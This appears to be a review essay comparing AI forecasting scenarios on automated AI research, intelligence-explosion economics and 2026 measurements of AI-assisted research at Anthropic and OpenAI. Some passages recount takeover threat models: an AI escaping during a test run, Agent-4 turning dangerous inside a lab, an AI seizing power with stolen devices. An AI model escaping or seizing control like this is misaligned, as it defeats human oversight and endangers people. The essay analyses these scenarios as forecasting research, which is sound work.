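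In L Rudolf L's scenario, Anthropic develops AIs in 2028 that are superhuman at coding, mathematics and AI research. *AI 2027* reaches a comparable point in 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of that year. L Rudolf L's automated researchers have to wait for compute-heavy experiments. They are also far better than people at any short task, but they don't have the same advantage in research taste. The companies expect this to change as they train the AIs on longer tasks and as copies of the AIs build up shared knowledge of which methods work.

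In the early 2030s, the AIs are only about as good as people at long tasks with no clear measure of success. People therefore still direct companies, governments and research programmes, though they delegate more and more.

Some readers found this too slow. One agreed that a shortage of compute for experiments would hold research back, but calculated that superintelligence would still follow in less than a year. Another objected that AI progress seemed to slow down mysteriously around 2030. L Rudolf L replied that it does not slow down. In the scenario, AIs after about 2028 do research at unprecedented speed and keep getting more intelligent, but they sometimes need expensive experiments, and by then hardly anything in the world is held back by a lack of intelligence.

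In that reply, the slow outcome depends on events outside the laboratory as well as inside it. In the scenario, self-expanding industry is on course to cover a planet by 2055. A reader who took the planet to be Mars, with a surface of 55 million square miles, found the date reasonable if the number of robot factories doubled about once a year. Starting from one square mile, covering the planet would take about 26 doublings, or 26 years. The reader thought far more advanced technology could double in a week or less, as grass and algae do, so 26 doublings would take at most half a year. The estimates differ because L Rudolf L and the reader disagree about how much superhuman AI would improve industrial technology.

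L Rudolf L also assumes that researchers make good progress on alignment. By 2027 they know how to train a model so that it accepts later changes to its goals, and its successors mostly do as people ask. One reader called this part "handwavily" solved. People still lose much of their control. Even if every AI obeys, some orders bring more power than others, and the people who gave them can do more later. Over time, the future depends less on what most people wanted than on what spreads fastest.

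This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear, and it happens in a world where AI research has been automated for years. A scenario can therefore include both slow disempowerment and automated research, at least if superhuman researchers do not quickly transform everything else.

### Whether people would go along with it

Slow accounts give people years to notice what is happening, and the philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks people would react more strongly than these accounts allow for. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) groups Kulveit and colleagues' paper with several similar ones. In one of them, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, manipulation, surveillance, security threats and economic disruption slowly weaken society until some event makes it collapse.

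Jedlička's main complaint is that these accounts describe feedback that makes the danger worse and leave out feedback that would hold it back. They also assume that AI keeps improving without interruption. He points to Ishizaki and Sugiyama (2025), who model AIs that reach a technological singularity by improving themselves and state that their model allows for no outside disruption except limited resources. Real technologies develop among governments, companies and movements that may promote, redirect or fight them.

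Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that comes from expecting advanced AI, whether or not the AI ever arrives. He expects something similar to a bank run, in which customers who believe a sound bank is about to fail withdraw their money and may cause it to fail. People who believed that machines were about to replace them might organise against it well before the machines could do so.

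Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance through regulation, taxes on AI revenue and social norms against handing decisions to machines. They expect these to be mostly stopgaps, because companies and countries that ignored them would gain an advantage. Jedlička is therefore wrong to suggest that they forgot about opposition, though he has found a weakness in how they treat its timing. They explain well why protest would fail once the state no longer needed its citizens, but say less about the years before that, when strikes, elections and court cases would still work.

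Governments might also guarantee their people's future before they had to. In L Rudolf L's scenario, the Chinese Communist Party commits, after a power struggle, to the permanent existence of at least a billion Han Chinese people. A reader suggested that citizens ask for such guarantees now, while they still have economic value to bargain with. A future government might ignore the promise, but AIs that reliably enforced the law could make it harder to break.

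The time available for such a response depends on the automation of AI research, the subject Kulveit and colleagues discuss least. A movement that needs ten years to change the law can succeed if AI takes over jobs in twenty years, but not if it takes them over in three. Jedlička's argument depends less on the pace, since an alarming forecast can provoke people before the technology exists.

### What happens if AI research is automated first

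In *Automating AI Research*, published in his newsletter *Import AI*, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) put the chance at 60 per cent or more that AI research with no human involvement happens by the end of 2028. By this he means an AI that could plausibly build its own successor.

If superintelligence followed as quickly as it does in *AI 2027*, it could exist before 2030. Slow disempowerment would hardly have begun by then, and labour's share of American income would still have to fall most of the way to zero. Kulveit and colleagues quote a later estimate by Critch, who saw a 50 per cent chance, on top of other dangers, that humanity would gradually hand control of the Earth to AGI in a way that led to extinction. He placed four-fifths of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050, so a hostile superintelligence in 2029 would leave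 no time for the gradual handover.

The objection holds if automated research quickly leads to a superintelligence that wants control and can take it. Even then, some disempowerment could happen first and make the takeover easier. In *AI 2027*, politicians and military leaders come to rely on Agent-5's advice more than two years before an AI kills nearly everyone.

If AI research speeds up but the AIs remain obedient, the argument about gradual disempowerment could become more urgent. Companies could replace most workers sooner, and lawmakers would have less time to respond. Kulveit and colleagues stress that people could lose their influence even if every AI did exactly what its user asked. Millidge's aristocrats lost power during rapid growth, and the faster an economy grows, the less its existing owners can rely on what they already have. Such disempowerment might take only a few years.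 It would be gradual in the sense that it resulted from many separate decisions, without anyone seizing power.

But obedient superhuman AIs could also help people avoid this outcome by forecasting where a policy would lead, negotiating agreements between rival companies and representing people who could no longer follow events themselves. Kulveit and colleagues include AI delegates and better forecasting among their proposals, though they emphasise that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

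In the comments on *A History of the Future*, L Rudolf L wrote that more intelligence makes competition tighter and leaves less room for anything inefficient, but also thought it plausible that some set of values could become permanent. A reader replied that keeping human values would use so little of an AI economy's resources that even fierce competition would not eliminate them.

How far a company falls behind its rivals by looking after people depends on how much doing so slows its growth. Suppose two companies start at the same size. One doubles every year, while the other looks after people and grows by 99.9 per cent a year. After 20 years the second is only about 1 per cent smaller. If looking after people cut its growth to 90 per cent a year, it would be about a third of the first company's size. The slowdown would probably be greatest early on, when people still held many of the jobs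 and replacing them brought the largest gains.

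## Why the scenarios differ

*Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* are the only scenarios with enough figures for a direct comparison. *Situational Awareness* estimates the total progress from a year of automated research, while *AI 2027* gives a series of progress multipliers. When converted to the same unit, the two forecasts are close. Both depend on assumptions about diminishing returns, chips and research taste that other writers reject. The scenarios with slower progress also describe a different kind of danger.

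### Two forecasts on one scale

Aschenbrenner expects automated AI researchers to make ten years of algorithmic progress in a year or less. *AI 2027* doesn't state a comparable total, but adding up its research speed multipliers for each month gives the equivalent number of months of ordinary research.

| 2027 | Progress multiplier | Months of ordinary progress | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
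| January–February | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| March–May | 4 | 12 | 18 |
| June–July | 10 | 20 | 38 |
| August | 25 | 25 | 63 |
| September–October | 50 | 100 | 163 |

The total of 163 months is about 13.6 years of progress. This sum uses a constant multiplier within each month, although AI improves gradually in the story. The total depends most on the last few months. If Agent-4 had arrived in October instead of September, it would be 138 months, or 11.5 years. Adding November and December 2026 at a multiplier of 1.5 extends the period to a full year and raises the total to 166 months, or 13.8 years.

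The two forecasts describe a similar acceleration, but they are not independent evidence for it, because Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner had both worked at OpenAI and both relied on informal estimates from people at leading AI companies.

Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* differ much more on how far away superintelligence is. Aschenbrenner thinks that about ten years of algorithmic progress, together with more compute, could take AI from the level of a good researcher to superintelligence. *AI 2027*'s takeoff supplement divides the path from the superhuman coder to superintelligence into three stages, which people alone would need a median of 4, 19 and 95 years to complete. These add up to 118 years, although a sum of medians gives only a rough total. If AI made research a constant 10 times faster, the three stages would take almost 12 years. In the story they are completed within 2027 because the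 multiplier keeps rising, towards 2,000. Part of the gap between the two estimates comes from definitions, since the supplement sets a demanding test for superintelligence and Aschenbrenner sets none.

### Do ideas get harder to find faster than AI improves?

The multiplier rises only if AI improves faster than research gets harder. Eth and Davidson (2025) illustrate this condition with a toy model in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

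In the toy model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. Once the AI has written two papers, its software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. Suppose the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18. The two researchers need three months for the second doubling, and the resulting four need 4.5 months for the third. The workforce keeps growing, but progress slows because each doubling takes longer than the last.

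Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers and the third 4.5. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. Each takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so an endless series of them would fit into

2 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 8 months.

The dividing line is a doubling that takes exactly twice as many papers as the last. Progress then continues at a steady exponential rate.

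Eth and Davidson use *r*, the number from *AI 2027*'s takeoff model, to measure how many times software doubles each time total research effort doubles. Software doubles when AI can do twice as much useful research on the same chips, whether by running more efficiently or by being more capable. If *r* is above 1, a software intelligence explosion follows, at least until *r* falls. Each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

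Their two examples start with a first doubling that takes a month.

- With *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last. Five doublings take about 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes 32 times as good in about 300 days and then improves ever more slowly.
- With *r* = 3, each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the last. The same five doublings take about 73 days, and all later ones would fit into the following eight days if nothing stopped them.

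The doublings would stop at some point, because a fixed number of chips can do only so much. In the first example, progress in the first year is perhaps as fast as present AI progress, including the growth in hardware, and it starts from AI that can already replace human researchers. In a more extreme case, with *r* = 0.9 and a first doubling in three days, the first year contains about five years of progress at the present rate, the second 1.5 years and the third one year. A very fast year is therefore possible without a self-sustaining explosion, and someone living through it might not be able to tell whether such an explosion was under way.

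Most of the evidence for *r* comes from Epoch AI. It estimates *r* for image recognition at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4, by comparing growth in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers who publish in the field. The central estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of optimisation), 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson roughly estimate an *r* of about 4 for algorithms in general, because typical efficiency grew by 28 per cent a year while the American programming workforce grew by about 7 per cent.

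They raise these figures twice, perhaps doubling them each time, to account for improvements made after the main training run and for new abilities that efficiency measures miss. This gives a best guess of between 1 and 4. The *AI 2027* estimate of about 4 is at the top of this range. The range depends on the two upward adjustments, which are judgments, and the best measurement behind it is compatible with a value below 1.

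The value must also fall eventually. Eth and Davidson expect it to stay above 1 for some time because current training is so inefficient. A brain performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and a person takes roughly 10⁹ seconds to grow up, so human learning takes about 10²⁴ calculations. In early 2025 the largest AI training runs used close to 100 times as many. Matching the brain's efficiency would yield 2 of the 5 orders of magnitude that Aschenbrenner needs. The possible gain could be larger, because the first automated researchers will probably take more compute to train than those runs did, and nothing suggests that the brain is the limit of efficiency.

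### How far extra researchers can replace chips

Like Aschenbrenner's figures, these estimates come from years when researchers were also getting more chips, so a larger workforce without more chips might achieve less than *r* suggests. According to an automatically generated summary, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* corrects for this by giving compute about two-thirds of the weight in research and labour one-third, which cuts the effective return to labour to about a third of its original value. Applying the same cut to Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4 gives 0.3 to 1.3, most of which is too low for an explosion.

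Some sceptics go further and argue that scarce chips put a ceiling on speed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out this argument in order to answer it. Economists often describe production with the formula

*Y* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here *Y* is the speed of research, *K* is compute and *L* is labour, all equal to 1 today. ρ (rho) describes how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative and compute stays at 1, adding labour shrinks the second term towards zero, and speed cannot rise above ½^(1/ρ). With ρ = −0.2, the limit is ½^(−5), or 32 times the present speed.

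Comparing these ceilings with the multipliers in the scenarios shows what each forecast has to assume.

| ρ | Maximum speed-up with present chips | Fastest forecast that fits |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | None of those below |
| −0.4 | About 6 | *AI 2027*'s superhuman coder (5) |
| −0.2 | 32 | Aschenbrenner's average (10); *AI 2027*'s superhuman AI researcher (25) |
| −0.15 | About 100 | Agent-4 (50) |
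| −0.1 | About 1,000 | *AI 2027*'s superintelligent AI researcher (250) |
| 0 | No maximum | *AI 2027*'s superintelligence (2,000) |

The ceilings assume unlimited labour. With the millionfold increase in research effort that Aschenbrenner describes, the formula gives a speed-up of about 24 if ρ is −0.2 and 5.6 if it is −0.4. His forecast is therefore compatible with a moderate shortage of chips that would rule out the later stages of *AI 2027*.

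Epoch AI cites an estimate of −0.4 for American manufacturing as an example of how a shortage of one input can limit production. Neither forecast is possible at that value. The usual estimates for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15.

Forethought's note gives several reasons to expect a value closer to zero in AI research. Economists have mostly studied cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, but automation would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measured the effect of more workers, not of cleverer or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods tend to show weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because companies eventually reorganise to use whatever has become plentiful. Reorganising might take a factory years but fast AIs only days or weeks.

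A more specific reply is that researchers need chips only to run experiments, and if algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments of the same kind on the same chips. Sceptics answer that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest models, which keep growing. However, over the past decade the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so researchers could run fewer experiments near that size, yet progress did not slow down. This is good evidence that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments, and OpenAI did predict some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But this evidence does not show that relying on small experiments would still work with a thousand times as many researchers per chip.

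The note also argues from intuition. Its author finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers could not speed up progress at least tenfold, and settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0. The note acknowledges that a sceptic could accept the low ceiling instead. The author gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that algorithms alone would yield 5 OOMs in less than a year. That outcome is almost exactly Aschenbrenner's central case, so one of the main defenders of the software intelligence explosion considers it less likely than not.

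Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour can replace compute at AI companies. They used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years, and the companies used much more of it per employee, which suggests that compute and labour are good substitutes. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58, and any value above 1 allows an intelligence explosion if returns to research are high enough.

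Their second version counts experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw compute. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, but companies did not replace experiments with people. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero means that extra researchers are useless without more experiments. In that case, an explosion would require ideas to become so much easier to find that human researchers could cause one unaided, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

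Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right. The second assumes that every company divided its compute in the same ratio every year. This assumption is particularly weak because the ratio comes from one news report about OpenAI in 2024. It also fixes the number of large experiments in advance, but Forethought's argument depends on that number having fallen. The contrast between 2.58 and zero is therefore most useful for showing that a reasonable change in the model can reverse the conclusion.

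In a newer paper, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate how much each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of capabilities raises the productivity of AI research, which avoids choosing a separate value for each bottleneck. They calculate that progress would keep accelerating, with no growth in compute or staff, if each point raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Their rough estimate for the period since the launch of coding agents is 9 per cent. Over ten points, a 9 per cent gain per point would make research about 2.4 times as productive, and a 15 per cent gain about 4 times.

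By this estimate a self-sustaining acceleration has not begun, but Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been getting stronger. In their models, diminishing returns or a bottleneck can prevent an intelligence explosion even after full automation, contrary to Good's claim that one would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration very loose. They do not find the evidence for any proposed bottleneck overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. A forecaster who assumes either a hard ceiling on speed or no ceiling is therefore guessing.

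### Whether AI can learn research taste

Research taste matters so much in these forecasts because it lets AIs make more progress with a limited supply of chips. If the AIs in *AI 2027* had learned only to code, the multiplier would have stayed at 4 from March onwards, and the ten months to October would have contained 38 months of progress instead of 163.

Kokotajlo and Lifland believe AI could have much better research taste, or skill at choosing experiments, than the best humans. They think an AI at the limits of intelligence could make research at least 1,000 times as productive through taste alone. They see no sharp drop in returns among the best human researchers and no reason to think people are close to the limit. This suggests that better taste is possible, but it doesn't show how an AI would acquire it.

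A company trains an AI to code by running the programs it writes and rewarding it when they pass their tests. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest similar exercises for research. An AI could try to reproduce a published paper, improve on the best known result or predict the outcome of an experiment before anyone runs it. A company could also ask a model whose training data ended six months ago to pick the research directions that have since led to breakthroughs.

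They admit that correct answers are hard to obtain for such exercises, and that this might be a huge obstacle. They reply that advanced coding has the same problem, since no simple test shows whether a program is secure, clean and true to what the scientist wanted. Any company with a superhuman coder, they argue, must already have found a way to train for judgment. This is a fair point about design and quality, but research outcomes take longer to check and use more chips. A company can test a program millions of times, while each large experiment yields only one result and takes chips away from other work. Training taste might therefore be limited by the same shortage of chips for experiments that taste is supposed to overcome.

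In early 2026, many researchers thought that AI agents could contribute to research by themselves but made only the easiest improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps someone pick apples. A robot that cannot reach the higher branches helps a lot at first and then has little left to do. Better judgment about which ideas to try would help a lot, because researchers spend so much of their time on ideas that fail. In a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, most of the work behind each improvement went into failed ideas, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

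Human researchers might make up for some of what AI lacks. Eth and Davidson point out that if AI did 95 per cent of the tasks, the researchers could all move to the remaining 5 per cent, which would receive 20 times as much attention. That would help if the remaining tasks were laborious, but less if they required a few exceptional people to have good ideas, because researchers who moved over from coding would not have better taste than those already doing them.

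The length of takeoff in each scenario depends largely on its author's view of this question. In Cotra's scenario, one model learns all of a scientist's skills together, so there is no period when AI can code but not choose experiments. Aschenbrenner allows a couple of years to automate the last tasks. In L Rudolf L's history, AI is superhuman at short research tasks in 2028, but people still direct research programmes in the early 2030s.

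### How large a lead the danger requires

The scenarios also assume different speeds of AI research because they describe different dangers. An AI that seizes power against resistance needs abilities its opponents cannot match, and fast research is one way to get them.

In *AI 2027*, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain in October 2027. If DeepCent follows the same path, it is where OpenBrain was at the end of August, and it lacks the progress OpenBrain made in September and October. By the monthly totals, that progress equals 100 months of ordinary research, or more than eight years. A two-month lead would have equaled eight months of ordinary research in the spring, and only two without automation. Whitfill and Wu quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that "a temporary lead" could become "a durable advantage" because AI systems can eventually help to make smarter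 ones.

A lead equal to eight years of algorithmic progress makes a sudden takeover much easier to imagine, whether by an AI or by a small group of people. It would not necessarily bring an equal lead in military or political power, particularly if research is running into diminishing returns. Writers who reject fast automated research have to give the AI some other advantage, as Gwern does by giving Clippy a billion stolen devices.

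Speed also weakens the defences. Eth and Davidson note that many proposed rules apply to AI systems trained with more than a certain amount of compute. During a software intelligence explosion, a company could build far more dangerous systems without more chips, so such a limit would soon be out of date. Governments would have to monitor the company's research and test the models it used internally.

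Gradual disempowerment requires none of this and can happen even if every company has equally good AI. Kulveit and colleagues therefore don't have to specify how fast AI research proceeds, but their scenario requires AI to become competent at most kinds of work, and companies and governments to adopt it.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow from broad capabilities. AI might rapidly get better at making algorithms more efficient without improving as fast at the rest of the economy's work. This might produce very little gradual disempowerment. Whether it could produce a sudden takeover depends on how many other skills a takeover requires, since hacking is similar to coding but running an economy without people is not.

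### The case for slow effects

The best-known argument against rapid change is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*. They expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades, as electricity did. By "normal" they mean that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, and that institutions will shape what it does.

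Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from research to social effects into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, users learn to work with the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan cites figures showing that 40 per cent of American adults use generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The slowest stage may have little to do with technology. American air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century equipment, although everyone can see the harm the delay causes.

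Narayanan and Kapoor say less about automated AI research than many readers expected because they do not think the outcome depends on it, as they explain in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They argue that AI can improve its own design but cannot remove external obstacles, such as a lack of real-world experience or a law that forbids its use. They also think that AI researchers are nowhere near automating their own work. In their view, benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, which gives society many chances to intervene. They add that keeping AI under control without fully aligning it does not seem especially hard.

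Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes *AI 2027* and Narayanan and Kapoor as differing over where AI progress happens. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence emerges from a fairly isolated laboratory, while Narayanan and Kapoor think progress comes from repeated exchanges between research and practical use. Narayanan's example is the self-driving car, which took decades because developers had to learn from using it in traffic.

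This argument is strong when applied to the economy but weaker when applied to takeover. Agent-4 is never released to the public. It becomes dangerous while the company is using it for AI research, before customers, regulators or courts have any influence. HQU escapes during a test run. Using AI for a company's own research is also deployment, and it meets few of the obstacles that slow deployment elsewhere, because the users are AI experts and the work is done on computers. Narayanan and Kapoor would have to show that an AI trained inside such a company could not become dangerous. Their claim about learning from the real world is relevant, but it is better support for expecting slower progress than for concluding that such an AI would be safe.

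The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI will probably enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will not face the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Each side therefore considers the other's main argument irrelevant. Past rates of adoption are a poor guide to the future if AI can automate research and gain general ability from it. But if general ability requires years of practical experience, faster research inside a company does not lead to superintelligence.

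### What the two sides agree on

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027*. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini organised it and wrote the first draft. The statement uses "strong AGI" to mean AI that can learn, adapt and cooperate at least as well as top humans and do virtually everything they can, faster and more cheaply.

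"AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI is developed. Both expect that if AI automates part of the research process before then, another part will become the bottleneck, and research will speed up without changing dramatically. They also agree that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their normal-technology framework would have failed in that case. In an earlier essay, they wrote that they were more likely to be wrong if AI learned to improve itself.

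Narayanan and Kapoor do not think a company can build strong AGI in a laboratory by making language models larger, because the AI would have to learn from the world, which would limit how fast it could improve. The *AI 2027* team, by contrast, expects progress to accelerate dramatically once AI has fully automated AI research. Both groups thought AI might match experts on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still fail at booking a flight. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that benchmarks measure the wrong thing, while the *AI 2027* team considers some benchmarks important evidence about automated research.

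The whole group expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that the world in early 2029 would look much as it did in 2025. The *AI 2027* team agreed "only barely", with medians of 2030, 2035 and 2033. They would be unlikely to agree to the same statement after their later forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The agreement on policy is more durable because it does not depend on dates. Both sides want independent audits, whistleblower protections, and governments that understand the technology. They also agree that rapidly improving AI in secret would be dangerous, whether or not it led to superintelligence.

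### What each account was for, and when its author wrote it

Some of the differences in speed come from which year of a forecast a scenario depicts, rather than from disagreement. *AI 2027* follows the single most likely year for strong AGI, but when it appeared, the three authors who later signed the joint statement had median forecasts of 2028, 2031 and 2031. A story set in the median year would have moved more slowly while representing the same beliefs.

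Writers choose the speed of a warning story to suit the warning. Gwern chose a timeline of one month to show how fast a takeover could happen, while Yudkowsky and Soares slowed Sable down so that readers could follow. Neither pace is a forecast, so averaging them with those in other scenarios would be a mistake.

*AI 2040* is a policy plan, so its agreement comes in 2029, a year before the companies would otherwise have automated AI research. A plan that began after that would be too late. *AI 2040* recommends the ten slow years that follow rather than predicting them. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe their view as "as much a prescription as a prediction". They decline to write scenarios for 2035 or 2045 because they think human choices could still lead to very different futures, including one like *AI 2027*.

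The year a scenario was written affected the evidence available more than the dates predicted. In 2021 Kokotajlo had to imagine useful chatbots. Aschenbrenner could extrapolate from the progress between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and *AI 2027* could also use METR's time horizons. Yet most of the dated accounts place the automation of AI research between 2027 and 2030. The predicted dates have not kept moving later, as they might have if they were based on hope or fear alone. But Kokotajlo wrote or helped write three of these accounts, and other authors read them, so the agreement on dates is weaker evidence than the number of accounts suggests.

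## How the assumptions compare with measurements up to late 2026

By late 2026 no company had automated its AI research, so nobody could check whether automated researchers would make ten years of progress in one year. Observers could check some earlier steps, such as the progress multiplier in *AI 2027*, which is 1.5 for early 2026 and about 2 for the end of the year. Several scenarios also assume that AI will master coding before research taste, and that companies will keep racing even when their AIs behave dangerously.

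Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. Most of the figures from 2026 are therefore self-reported by companies. A company that sells AI benefits from showing how much work its product does, but it may also prefer to stay below the thresholds in its own safety policy, so the direction of any bias is hard to guess.

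### Code written by AI and the speed of research

In mid-2026 Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's new code. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, people at Anthropic could not review code as quickly as Claude produced it, which the company called a textbook example of Amdahl's law. The 80 per cent figure therefore does not mean that research became five times as fast.

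Suppose that research staff used to spend 40 per cent of their time writing code, and that AI now does 80 per cent of the writing at no cost to them. The same work then takes

60 + 0.2 × 40 = 68 per cent

of the old time, so each person gets about 1.5 times as much done. By the rule of thumb that Kwa applied to Anthropic, this labour would make research only 1.2 times as fast, because the supply of chips has not changed. If AI wrote all the code, the figure would be 1.3. Time spent reviewing AI's code would lower both figures. They could also be too low, since cheap code lets researchers run experiments that nobody would have bothered to program by hand.

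Staff surveys come closer to measuring productivity, but people may misjudge their own. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about 4 times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. In an experiment with early-2025 tools, AI made experienced programmers less productive.

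### Estimates of the multiplier

Anthropic came closest to estimating a progress multiplier in its August 2026 risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company found that AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not believe it had doubled the speed. In July, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model was "not close to substituting for" its research scientists and engineers. The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI.

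| Speed-up | What it compares | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 to 2 | Technical workers' productivity with and without AI | The workers' own (self-reported) |
| About 4 | Anthropic staff's productivity with and without Claude | The staff's own (self-reported) |
| Less than 2 | Anthropic's research with and without AI | Anthropic's (self-reported) |
| About 2, plausibly 1.3 to 3 | Anthropic's AI progress now and in the past, from all causes | METR's |
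| 1.5, rising to about 2 | Algorithmic progress with and without AI during 2026 | *AI 2027*'s forecast |

METR's estimate is the only one in the table in which an outside organisation assessed a company's progress. If AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration, as METR guessed, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. This fits Anthropic's statement that the speed-up was less than twofold.

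The multiplier could still be higher than 1.8. It counts only algorithmic progress, and AI does little so far to increase a company's supply of chips. If METR's figure covers compute as well, and algorithms account for half of normal progress, the multiplier *m* satisfies

0.5*m* + 0.5 = 1.8,

which gives 2.6. Whether *AI 2027* was ahead of events or behind them therefore depends on what exactly METR's estimate includes.

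On this evidence, a multiplier of 1.5 for 2026 looks reasonable and one of 4 or more unlikely. The evidence is too imprecise to show whether the scenario is on schedule or a year early. Even an exact match would be weak evidence about the multipliers of 25 and 50 later in the scenario. AI could reach 1.5 mainly by helping with code, but the later multipliers require research taste far above the human level.

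### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype measure, the R&D Automation Index, and reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the underlying scale, which Epoch AI developed and which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). "Leads" means AL4, where a person gives a high-level instruction and supervises while AI completes most of the task. At AL3, the level below, AI does large parts of a task under close direction.

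Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February according to Mint, or 1 per cent in March according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of the work, but Anthropic found no area in which it reached AL5.

Anthropic calculated all these figures about itself from internal records, including Slack messages. They measure how people and AI divide the work, not how much faster it gets done. If the tasks that Claude led had taken 26 per cent of staff time and now took none, the staff could do 1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as much. In practice, people still supervise those tasks, but Claude also saves them time on others. The index also does not measure whether Claude leads the tasks that matter most. A company could automate most of its routine work and still depend on a few people to choose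 its experiments.

### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set OpenAI's research priorities and judge which results to pursue. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

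In mid-August OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday, or roughly one agent running round the clock for each person. Before June, its agents ran for fewer total hours than its staff worked. *AI 2027*'s superhuman coder requires 30 agents per researcher, each working 30 times as fast as the company's best programmer. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

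Over the previous six months, people had also intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. When OpenAI sorted its coding agents' output tokens by type of research work, it found that every type had grown since January, especially technical help and monitoring of runs. High-level planning was still a very small share of the total.

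OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but the company also had far more compute. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time. Its figures fit the order in which forecasters expect tasks to be automated, with coding and running experiments well ahead of choosing which experiments to run.

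### Agents that run a research project alone

It is harder to measure how well AI can choose experiments and interpret their results. In most tests of AI research, agents try to improve a score that a program can check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues instead gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model's data has changed. The researchers who wrote the two papers graded the results.

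Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage, and extra computing power for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

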